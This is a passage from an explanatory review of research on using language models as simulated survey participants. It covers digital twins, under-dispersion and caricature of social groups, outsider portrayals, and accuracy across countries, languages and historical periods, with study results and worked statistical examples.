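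The difference between the two studies' results seems to come more from how closely the questions match the information in the twin's prompt than from the use of interviews. Park and colleagues got almost identical accuracy from interviews and from survey answers. The newer model may also account for some of the difference. The General Social Survey covers work, family, religion and politics, and so do the interviews. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a twin of a full-time student can infer that the student has no supervisor at work. The Columbia twins had to infer opinions on hiring algorithms from personality tests.

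In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about their work, built agents from the transcripts, and had both the workers and the agents evaluate ideas for new AI products. The spread of the agents' answers was about right, but interviews alone weren't enough for the agents to reproduce the particular people they were based on. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth its cost for predicting answers about fitness.

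Collecting enough data on a person may take less than two hours. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, still well above the 60.4% from demographics. Peng and colleagues also found that a summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well.

Three members of Park's team have since founded Simile, a company that simulates people and has raised $100 million, and another holds shares in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. The interview transcripts are too personal to publish. Outside researchers can apply for the survey answers and the twins' responses and check the scores, but they can't rebuild the twins from the interviews.

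## Do simulated participants flatten or caricature social groups?

A digital twin needs a great deal of data about one person, but most silicon samples use only a few demographic facts. The model fills in the rest from associations in its training text with groups such as women, Black Americans, Republicans or retired people. Critics say that the results flatten or stereotype these groups, but those words refer to four different faults. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 farmers, asks them to rate electric tractors from 0 to 100, and then asks about other subjects.

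- *Under-dispersion:* the answers vary too little. Real farmers' ratings run from 0 to 100, but nearly all the simulated ones fall between 40 and 50.
- *Caricature:* the simulated farmers show supposedly typical traits more strongly than real farmers do. Whatever the question, they bring up the harvest.
- *Out-group portrayal:* the answers resemble what people who don't farm imagine a farmer would say.
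- *Unrealistic combinations:* each answer is common among farmers, but no farmer would give that whole set of answers.

A sample can have one fault without the others, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Too little variety

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured under-dispersion in simulated answers from four earlier projects. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 0.5 means the simulated answers spread half as widely.

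| Human data | Model | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| American National Election Studies, four questions | GPT-3 | 0.99 |
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.58 |
| SocSci210 experiments | Socrates | 0.49 |

Only GPT-3, the oldest model and the only one without post-training, had the right spread. The subject may explain the difference instead, since the four questions were all political. Ahn and colleagues ran Socrates at a temperature of zero, which probably lowered its ratio.

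Under-dispersion distorts statistics even when every average is right, because a standard deviation that is too small inflates standardized effects. If the standard deviation is 10 in real answers but 5 in simulated ones, a difference of 2 points is an effect of 0.2 in the real data and 0.4 in the simulated data. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, which is 400 people for an effect of 0.2 and 100 for an effect of 0.4. A researcher who planned a study from the simulated answers would recruit 100 people per condition and have less than a 30% chance of detecting the real effect.

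Group membership also looks more important than it is. If two equally large parties have averages 2 points apart, party explains 1/(1 + SD²) of the total variation, where SD is the standard deviation within each party. That is about 1% when the SD is 10 and about 4% when it is 5. A simulation that produced an SD of 5 instead of 10 could therefore make party seem about four times as important, even if it got both parties' averages exactly right.

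Comparing only averages would miss all of this. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, simulated an unpublished 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles. For the number of packs bought, no model came as close to the human distributions as a baseline that used the overall human distribution for every experimental condition, even though some models matched the human averages well.

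Free-text answers show the same narrowing. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, ran studies with 3,200 people covering 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they compared 100 human answers with 100 from each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the answers were sorted into five categories, 100 replies from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. When asked what life is like for a non-binary person, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns, while one human participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they".

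### Exaggerated traits

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a way to measure caricature in written answers. In its example, GPT-4 wrote online comments about computers and electronics. It discussed computers when writing as "a person" but identity when writing as "a nonbinary person".

Their method has two steps. First, they train a classifier to tell the persona's comments from those of an unspecified person on the same topic. If it can't, there is no caricature. Then they measure whether the comment is closer to what the model writes about the topic without a persona, or to what it writes as the persona without a topic. Let s be the comment's position on a line between the vocabulary of the topic and the vocabulary of the persona. The exaggeration score is

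(s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic),

where s_topic and s_persona are the positions of the two reference texts. If these are −0.2 and 0.3, and the comment is at 0.1, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 (invented numbers). A score of 1 means that the persona talks about computers in the same way as it talks about nothing in particular.

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas with GPT-4. In the online comments, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced much more caricature than specific ones. The score compares GPT-4's writing only with other writing by GPT-4, so it doesn't measure how closely the simulations match the way real members of a group would have answered. It also misses stereotypes that don't make the comments sound exaggerated. The woman persona scored low, for example,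 even though its comments contained gender stereotypes, such as praise for a vacuum cleaner.

Chen and colleagues compared simulated answers with survey answers from real people. In the American data, political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. In up to 41% of cases on the international questions, the simulated answers showed a large gap between groups where real people's answers showed almost none.

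Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the same exaggeration in newer models. Across three American surveys, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme. On the survey used to test it, its gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.2 times the real one, and its answers within each party spread only 41% as widely as people's did. But it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, while the two smaller open models answered them separately, which may explain some of the difference between the models.

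Models caricature musical tastes as well as political views. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as 9,249 Americans who had said in 2012 which of 17 kinds of music they liked. The 554,940 simulated respondents liked more kinds of music than the real ones. Their answers also exaggerated the links between musical taste and gender or race, and reproduced outdated links between taste and social class.

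Some studies find instead that simulated groups differ too little. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that groups that disagree strongly in real life often received very similar simulated answers. The way researchers prompt the models may explain part of the conflict between studies. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini and a Llama model either answered as a member of a group or predicted how the group would answer. When the models answered as a member, a classifier mostly did no better than chance at telling the groups apart, except on personality. When GPT-4o mini predicted a group's answers, the classifier identified the group more than 90% of the time on several subjects. Real people's answers were far harder to tell apart by group. Asking for predictions lets a model show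 disagreement between groups, but it may also encourage stereotypes.

### Describing a group from outside

A model's answers can be varied and mild but still sound like an outsider's. To test for this, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected two sets of human answers for each identity, one from members of the group answering as themselves and one from people outside it answering as they imagined a member would. They then checked which set the models' answers resembled more, using six measures of similarity for each of the four models. The table shows in how many of these comparisons the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers, for the three identities with the most consistent results on the first question.

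| Identity | "What is it like to be…?" (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models were also closer to outsiders in more than half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. Most other identities showed no consistent pattern. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rewrite it more positively, because naming an identity barely changed the answers.

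For example, when asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 once mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might think of that, but someone who has lived with impaired vision for decades has little reason to connect it with immigration policy.

Sometimes a researcher wants to simulate how one group sees another. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that if English people have a mistaken picture of the French, an accurate simulation of English people should reproduce the mistake. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) tests this kind of simulation with American partisans, who tend to think the other party views them in more extreme terms than it does. Portraying a group as outsiders see it is an error when the researcher presents the answers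 as the group's own.

### Views that don't belong together

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports that 44.5% of Americans in a Pew survey who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The paper tested whether models could write as such people, for example a liberal who wants more military spending. Seven models from 2023 wrote statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the view assigned in the prompt.

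With political personas, 92.5% of the statements supported the assigned view when it fitted the stereotype, compared with 75.9% when it didn't. The average gap across politics, race and gender was 9.7 percentage points. Even though the prompt explicitly included the person's opinion, the model sometimes wrote the stereotypical one instead. Shor and colleagues, who tested 18 models on American policy questions, similarly found that accuracy fell sharply for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans.

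Simulated people are too consistent in their opinions. Bang and colleagues found that opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and healthcare for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated respondents as among real ones. Most of the simulated respondents held consistent ideologies, whereas political scientists have known since the 1960s that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged are ideologically consistent.

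Comparing correlations still doesn't show whether any simulated respondent resembles a real one. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised the respondent coverage gap to measure this. They treat a person's answers to the whole questionnaire as one profile and look for the most similar simulated profile. Here is an invented example with four people, four simulated respondents and four yes-or-no questions.

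| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Differences from nearest simulated respondent | Differences from nearest other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| Noah | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Olga | no | no | no | no | 2 | 1 |
| Paul | no | no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Simulated A | yes | no | yes | no | | |
| Simulated B | no | yes | no | yes | | |
| Simulated C | yes | no | no | yes | | |
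| Simulated D | no | yes | yes | no | | |

On each question, half of each group says yes, so comparing the groups one question at a time would show a perfect match. But the simulation has nobody like Maya or Olga. The worst-matched people differ from their nearest simulated respondent on 2 of 4 answers, or 0.5, while no one differs from the nearest other person on more than 1 of 4, or 0.25. The respondent coverage gap is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. A value of 1 would mean the simulated respondents cover the population as well as another human sample would. With larger samples, Kumagae and Kaneko use the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the largest, so a few unusual people don't determine the result.

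They tested six models on 100 questions from each of two American surveys. For each combination of demographic facts, they compared 100 simulated respondents with 100 real ones.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | 2024 election study |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the human shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
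| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six language models did worse than drawing each answer independently, which ignores the connections between one person's opinions. The comparison favors the two statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the people they were trying to match, while the language models had only demographic facts. To see how much this mattered, they adjusted the simulated answers until the share giving each answer matched the human share. The language models then did better than independent draws but still worse than the statistical model of pairs, so the wrong shares explain only part of their poor performance.

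A high score can mean that simulated respondents cluster around typical people, so unusual people have no match. Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed this pattern on both surveys. On the election study, the other three models also produced respondents who were further from any real person than real people usually are from each other. This is the strongest evidence that models invent combinations of views, although a larger human sample might include people with those combinations.

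Coverage improves very slowly as simulated respondents are added. The researchers roughly estimate that it would take at least 500,000 of them to cover a group of 100 real people as well as a different 100 real people would. Stronger models and more reasoning generally helped, but no setting beat the statistical model of pairs.

### Possible causes

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace two of the faults to training. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and when the words "blind person" appear, the author is often a sighted person writing about blind people. A model trained on such text will learn the outsider's description. They also argue that training flattens groups because it rewards a model for predicting the most likely text.

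The argument about likely text is weaker. If 70% of writers continue a sentence one way and 30% another, a model gets the best training score by assigning the two continuations those same probabilities. Repeated samples from the model would then reproduce the disagreement. Pre-training therefore shouldn't remove variety by itself, though a model that predicts imperfectly may still lose some.

Post-training is a more likely cause of lost variety. Liu, Diab and Fried found that models tuned on human ratings followed personas better but expressed a narrower range of views. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed personas best and was also the least varied. The cleanest comparison is between versions of the open model Tulu 2 tuned on example replies and versions tuned on preferences between replies. The preference-tuned versions wrote less varied statements, by about 11% for the larger model and 17% for the smaller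 one. Training a model to refuse or moralize can't be the whole cause, because one model in the study of 16 identities gave answers that were too uniform even though its tuning data had no such examples.

Naming an identity in the prompt can lead to caricature. A real farmer asked about tractors may think about price, but a model simulating one has only his occupation to go on. This would explain why Cheng and colleagues saw less caricature on specific topics, which give the model something else to write about. A researcher who only wants a wide range of ideas may not need identities. In the study of 16 identities, personas made from hobbies, personality types or even astrological signs produced at least as wide a range of answers as demographic ones.

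### Remedies

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried replacing labels with names in prompts, such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man". Names often appear beside things their owners wrote, so they may lead a model to draw on the group's own words. The answers for Black men and Black women usually moved closer to those of real members, with Llama 2's answers for Black men an exception, but a gap remained. Names helped less for white men and women. They also can't convey most disabilities or a non-binary gender, the identities for which the models' answers most resembled those of outsiders.

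Raising the temperature adds randomness, not human variety. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 matched people only in how many unusual words it used, and its text was nonsense. Kumagae and Kaneko found that changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 moved a model's coverage gap by at most 0.033.

Even when randomness produces the right spread of answers, the variation comes from each simulated person answering inconsistently rather than from people holding different views. Suppose 30% of Democrats oppose a gun law. If every simulated Democrat opposes it with a probability of 30%, the overall share is right. But if the researcher asks again next week, about 42% of them will give a different answer (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), while most real people will repeat theirs.

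Bang and colleagues used a survey that asked people the same questions twice, ten days apart. They tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes, and several kinds of backstory. These remedies loosened the links between unrelated opinions, but mostly by making each simulated person less consistent. Their own method instead gives each persona a lasting level of interest in politics, a lasting set of values, and lasting disagreements with their party on some issues. Those with little interest in politics disagree with their party more often. The method then adjusts the answers to match published poll results for each party. The table shows results for the open model Qwen3.8, where a lower error means more realistic links between opinions.

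| Respondents | Error in correlations | Consistency, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Other personas, best settings | 1.46 to 1.87 | 33% to 59% |
| Other personas, made consistent | 2.24 to 2.54 | about human level |
| Personas with lasting differences | 1.68 | 95% |
| Another human sample | 1.10 | |

The new personas were the only ones that were both consistent and reasonably realistic, and they did well on two other surveys without retuning. But the adjustment needs a human poll on the same question, which a researcher with a new question won't have. The gains for GPT-6.1 Sol were also partial.

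Training a model on a small sample of human answers can restore much of the missing variety. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, simulated 929 people who played attackers in a security game and estimated which targets were defended. The people gave 340 different sets of estimates, while GPT-4.1 gave 19. After training on about 30 people's answers, the model gave at least 244, and the distributions of its answers moved much closer to the human ones. But no version of the model reproduced the original study's regression results, so the researchers recommend the method for designing studies but not for testing hypotheses.

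Ahn and colleagues found that a model can match the spread of human answers more closely while predicting those answers less accurately. Training GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the trained model was worse at predicting how individuals differed from the average on particular questions, and its error on the average answers rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

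## Do simulated participants work for other countries and languages?

Most of the evidence so far concerns Americans. Psychologists had a similar problem long before language models, because most of the people they studied came from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) explains that such people are unusual by world standards. They tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less deferential to authority. They also tend to group things differently. When asked which two of shampoo, hair and beard go together, they more often pick hair and beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pick shampoo and hair, because one is for washing the other.

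Language models may have the same bias because of who writes their training text. According to a United Nations estimate, almost half of the world's people had no internet access in 2023, so the text that developers collect online contains little of their writing. The people who rate answers during post-training also matter, because societies differ on what counts as offensive or harmful. For one early Anthropic model, most of these raters were North Americans.

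### Early measurements

In 2023, Atari and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries). The resemblance was even more strongly correlated with national income and human development (0.85 for each), so the model's answers may reflect rich countries as much as Western ones.

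In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues put 2,556 survey questions to an Anthropic model whose raters were North American. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's models ten survey questions that political scientists use to place 107 countries and territories on a two-dimensional map of national values. They later added GPT-4o to the study. When the prompt didn't specify a nationality, all five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan.

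These results describe the models' default answers, but someone simulating Jordanians would name Jordan in the prompt. When Tao and colleagues did so, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Its average distance from the real countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71% of countries. The match got much worse for Finland, where the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Switzerland and Taiwan. Naming the country helps most where the default answers were far off, and can make the answers less accurate where they were already close.

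Naming a country in the prompt can also push a model's answers too far. Durmus and colleagues gave a model a survey question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians called it unacceptable, and 42% called it acceptable. With no country in the prompt, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave "unacceptable" 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%.

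### Thirty European countries

These experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the country's name and how much could come from personal details. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) separated the two using the European Social Survey, which questions random samples of residents. Wang wrote backstories for 685 respondents from each of 30 countries, using up to 20 facts about each person, and had two open models answer 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and happiness. For each question, Wang measured the correlation between the real and simulated averages across the 30 countries. The figures below are for the more accurate model, Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters.

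In this study, adding a country label to backstories that contained only sex, age and birth year raised the median correlation from −0.03 to 0.52. The country's name alone, with no personal facts, also gave 0.52, while the full backstories gave 0.44. Political and economic facts tended to lower the correlation, and adding household income made the answers less accurate even on questions about income.

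The model sometimes ranked the countries backwards. On 13 of the 42 questions, a higher number means less of what the question asks about, but most of Wang's prompts gave only the range of numbers, not what the ends meant. Suppose people rate whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), and the average is 1.5 in the Netherlands and 2.8 in Hungary (invented numbers). A model whose training text correctly associates the Netherlands with tolerance, but which treats 5 as strong agreement, might give the Dutch 4.5 and the Hungarians 3.2, reversing the ranking.

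On the real version of that question, the correlation was −0.82. Ten of the 11 questions with backwards rankings were among the 13 with reversed scales. When Wang repeated part of the experiment with the ends of the scales described in words, adding the country's name improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on eight of the ten reversed ones that Wang analyzed. The same happened with the other model, Llama 3.1. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree about a country because only one of them labeled its scales.

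A single overall statistic would have hidden the problem. When Wang pooled all 42 questions, the correlation was 0.82, because some questions have scales from 0 to 10 and others from 1 to 4, and simply giving bigger numbers on the longer scales raises the correlation.

The model predicted almost none of the differences between people in the same country. The median correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts was at most 0.028 in any version of the main experiment, while a simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. When Wang ran the simulation twice, 95% of the variation within countries was random differences between runs.

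Wang also estimated each country's average without a language model, from the averages of the other countries in its region.

| Method | Median correlation with real national averages | Typical error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, full backstories | 0.44 | 18% |
| Average of neighboring countries | 0.55 | 5.6% |
| Region and national income per person | 0.62 | 5.2% |

The neighbors have only a small advantage in ranking, since Qwen reached 0.52 with the country's name alone, but they have a large advantage in estimating the actual averages, which held for 41 of the 42 questions. Qwen's averages were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria.

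The neighbors' answers are available only if someone has already asked them the same question, so we can learn little from the comparison about new questions or regions without surveys. Wang's two models were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and all the prompts were in English.

### What is said about a country

Wang concludes that naming a country leads the model to apply a general assumption about its people, which personal details don't change. For example, if the training text often describes Danes as trusting their police, a simulated Dane will report high trust whether she is a dentist or a warehouse worker. The simulation will correctly rank Denmark above countries with a reputation for corrupt police for trust, but it won't show which Danes distrust the police.

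This would explain why one word produced nearly all of the improvement and why more facts didn't add to it. It also fits the differences between questions. The correlations for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system were all near 0.80, and journalists and scholars write a great deal about these subjects. Little is published about how safe people in each country feel walking alone after dark, and the model ranked countries backwards on that question. However, that question also had a reversed scale, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

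Wang also replaced each country's name with another country's. On questions with ordinary scales, the correlation with people's real countries was 0.34, compared with 0.40 with no name and 0.56 with the right one, so the model was clearly using the name. But the answers matched the wrongly named country hardly any better than the real one, so a name doesn't simply override everything else in the prompt. Facts such as education and place of residence also hint at a person's country, and may have partly offset the wrong name.

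People make similar judgments about foreigners. Terracciano and colleagues found in 2005 that people from 49 cultures largely agree about national character, but that their impressions don't match the personalities researchers measure in each country. Wang's design can't show whether the model's associations come from survey results, online discussion or stereotypes, because any of the three would produce some agreement with real averages.

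### Newer models

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested much larger models on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 countries, including India, Kenya, Egypt, Morocco, Colombia and Mexico. They measured the gap between people's answers and each model's answers in English with no country mentioned. Then they translated the questions into the local language where it wasn't English, tried several ways of naming the country, and measured the gap again. The table gives the share of the original gap that each prompt removed, calculated from their averages. A negative number means the answers moved further from people's.

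| Model | Local language only | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from … would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | 6% | 11% |

Asking for a forecast worked better than asking the model to play a person, except with Claude. The percentages look low partly because each model gave one answer per question, while people's answers varied. Even the best single answer could not match that variation, so the table is better for comparing prompts than for judging the models' accuracy.

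Forecasts improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States, which matches what Tao and colleagues found with older models. Among topics, the gains were largest on religion, where national differences are large and well known. Trust in institutions was much harder to forecast. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it in India and missed how high it is in China. Trust was among the topics forecast best in Wang's study, but that study covered only Europe, where trust may follow national wealth and reputation more closely than it does worldwide.

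Wedgwood and colleagues also tried models built for Arabic (Jais), Russian (YandexGPT) and Hindi (Airavata). None forecast better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini in its own language. Airavata roughly tied with Claude on India, while Jais's forecasts for the Arab countries moved away from people's answers. The versions of Jais and YandexGPT they tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the test can't show how a large model trained mainly on Arabic or Russian would do.

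*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of people's moral values with the answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about moral principles and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The largest errors were for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and tests with Meta's and Google's models gave similar results. The researchers recruited people online, so the samples may be more educated and internationally connected than their countries as a whole. So although GPT-4o could place Jordan almost exactly on a map based on ten questions, it may not be able to describe the region's moral values.

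### Elections and opinions in single countries

Nearly all attempts to simulate voters concern the two-party system of the United States, according to *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a study of Czech voters. Votes are harder to predict when there are more parties. An American who wants higher taxes on the rich and stricter environmental rules will probably vote for the Democrats, but a German with the same views could choose the Social Democrats, the Greens or the Left.

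Germany is also a fairly favorable case, because it is a rich Western democracy with a large presence online. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 backstories of respondents to a survey on Germany's 2017 election, including their party ties and views on issues such as immigration. The model overestimated the vote for the Greens and the Left. It predicted typical party supporters well but missed the mix of considerations that decides other people's votes. The researchers suggest that the model may have applied American political conflicts to Germany, but they didn't test this.

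In a later project, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *United in Diversity?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to predict the 2024 European Parliament elections in all 27 member states. They built personas from 26,047 people who had answered the EU's Eurobarometer survey a year earlier. The simulation predicted the right winner in 11 countries. It overestimated turnout, predicting 83% on average when the actual figure was 49%. Its predictions were worst in Eastern European countries with Slavic languages, and they got worse when the personas included only demographics and no political attitudes. Llama 3.1 showed similar weaknesses.

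Votes may be easier to simulate than opinions. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024), which covers American, German and Chinese samples, found that GPT predicted votes much better than opinions. Opinions also proved difficult in Singapore, where Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 answer 30 times as each of 2,012 Singaporeans on immigration and on whether acts such as cheating are justifiable. The averages were moderately accurate, but the answers varied too little, and the patterns of which opinions went together bore little resemblance to those in the human data. Lam and colleagues cite another Singaporean study, by Tan and colleagues, in which simulations were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Accuracy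 for a country as a whole can therefore depend on its largest or best-documented groups.

### The language of the prompt

Researchers can vary a simulated participant's nationality and the language of the prompt separately. A Jordanian persona can answer questions in English, and a prompt in Arabic doesn't have to mention Jordan. Researchers sometimes change both at once, and then they can't tell which one caused a difference in the answers. Language is also a vague clue to nationality, since people speak Arabic, English and Spanish in many countries with different values.

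Changing the language of a question changes a model's answers, but does not reliably bring them closer to those of the people who speak that language. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model could express different cultural values when asked the same question in Chinese and in English. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and the answers to the Russian version were still closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion. The newer models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested gave noticeably different answers in local languages, but on average these were hardly closer to people's answers, and Qwen's were further away.

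By contrast, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), which also used the World Values Survey, concluded that the prompt's language can significantly steer models toward the opinions of a particular country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) varied the prompt's language and the persona's nationality separately in American and Chinese models. On the World Values Survey, answers moved closer to people's when the language matched the persona, so prompting in a country's language may work better alongside naming the country than instead of it.

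In the European election study, using local languages instead of English did not reliably improve predictions. Turnout predictions got worse in most of the countries where local languages were tested. Predictions of party shares were more accurate in English for Germany and Sweden, but slightly less accurate for France and Poland.

Zewail and colleagues tested whether using English had caused the errors in the models' moral estimates. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, then prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations.

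## Can a model answer for people of the past?

Researchers can't survey the dead, and polling began too recently to cover most of history. The Roper Center's archive holds 17,828 national surveys of American adults, and the oldest date from 1935. For earlier periods, researchers have to infer attitudes from indirect evidence, such as marriage and crime records or the words in books.

Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, proposed training models on the writing of past societies and using them as simulated historical participants. In an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Varnum imagined giving modern surveys and economic games to simulated Romans or Vikings. Psychologists find, for example, that men and women across the world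 today differ in how many partners they want. Finding the same difference in societies from centuries ago would strengthen the case that it is part of human nature. Varnum was inspired partly by evidence that today's models resemble WEIRD populations, which suggests that a model trained on other people's writing might resemble those people instead.

How well researchers can check such a simulation depends on the period. If a survey has run for decades, they can use a model to fill in a missing year and compare the result with other polls. If a model's training text ends shortly before an event, they can simulate reactions to the event and compare them with polls taken afterward. Neither comparison is possible for people who lived before polling began.

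### Filling gaps in a survey series

The General Social Survey has surveyed Americans since 1972, but most of its questions appeared in only one or two years. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, tried to estimate how people would have answered in the other years. They used 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions and reduced each answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree.

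This method uses Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to turn the wording of each question into a list of numbers, rather than prompting it with personas. The program also keeps a list for each respondent and each survey year. These lists start random, and training adjusts them until, together with the question's list, they predict the recorded answers. People who answer alike end up with similar lists. The program can then estimate how someone surveyed in 1990 would have answered a question that first appeared in 2006.

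To test this, Kim and Lee hid some of the answers, trained the program on the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. The table compares the real and predicted shares of people who agreed.

| Hidden answers | Correlation | Predictions within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers to a question | above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| Everyone's answers to a question in one year | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
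| Everyone's answers to a question in every year | 0.68 | 17.5% |

As with the digital twins made from interviews, the correlations are high partly because some answers are common and others rare, so a program could miss every change over time and still get a high correlation. A simple trend line fitted to each question's known results had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for Kim and Lee's program.

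But a trend line needs at least two known years, and 60% of the questions appeared in only one. With one known year to learn from, the program's average error was 5.1 points. Kim and Lee's benchmarks didn't include the simplest rule for such questions, which is to assume that opinion never changed.

They also compared their estimates with polls by other organizations that had asked matching questions. In years when the General Social Survey had not asked the question, the estimates differed from those polls by 12.0 points on average. The survey's real results differed from matching polls in the same year by almost as much, 11.2 points, because the polls used different samples and wording. The comparison therefore can't detect small errors in the estimates.

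The survey data on same-sex marriage covered only 2006 to 2018, and the program estimated support back to 1972. Its estimates tracked 16 outside polls taken between 1992 and 2015, but there were no matching polls for the two decades before 1992. The program was also less accurate for racial minorities, political independents, and people with less education or income.

### Predicting reactions to a new event

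GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 reached the United States. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used this timing to test whether the politics of 2019 could have predicted the split between liberals and conservatives over the pandemic.

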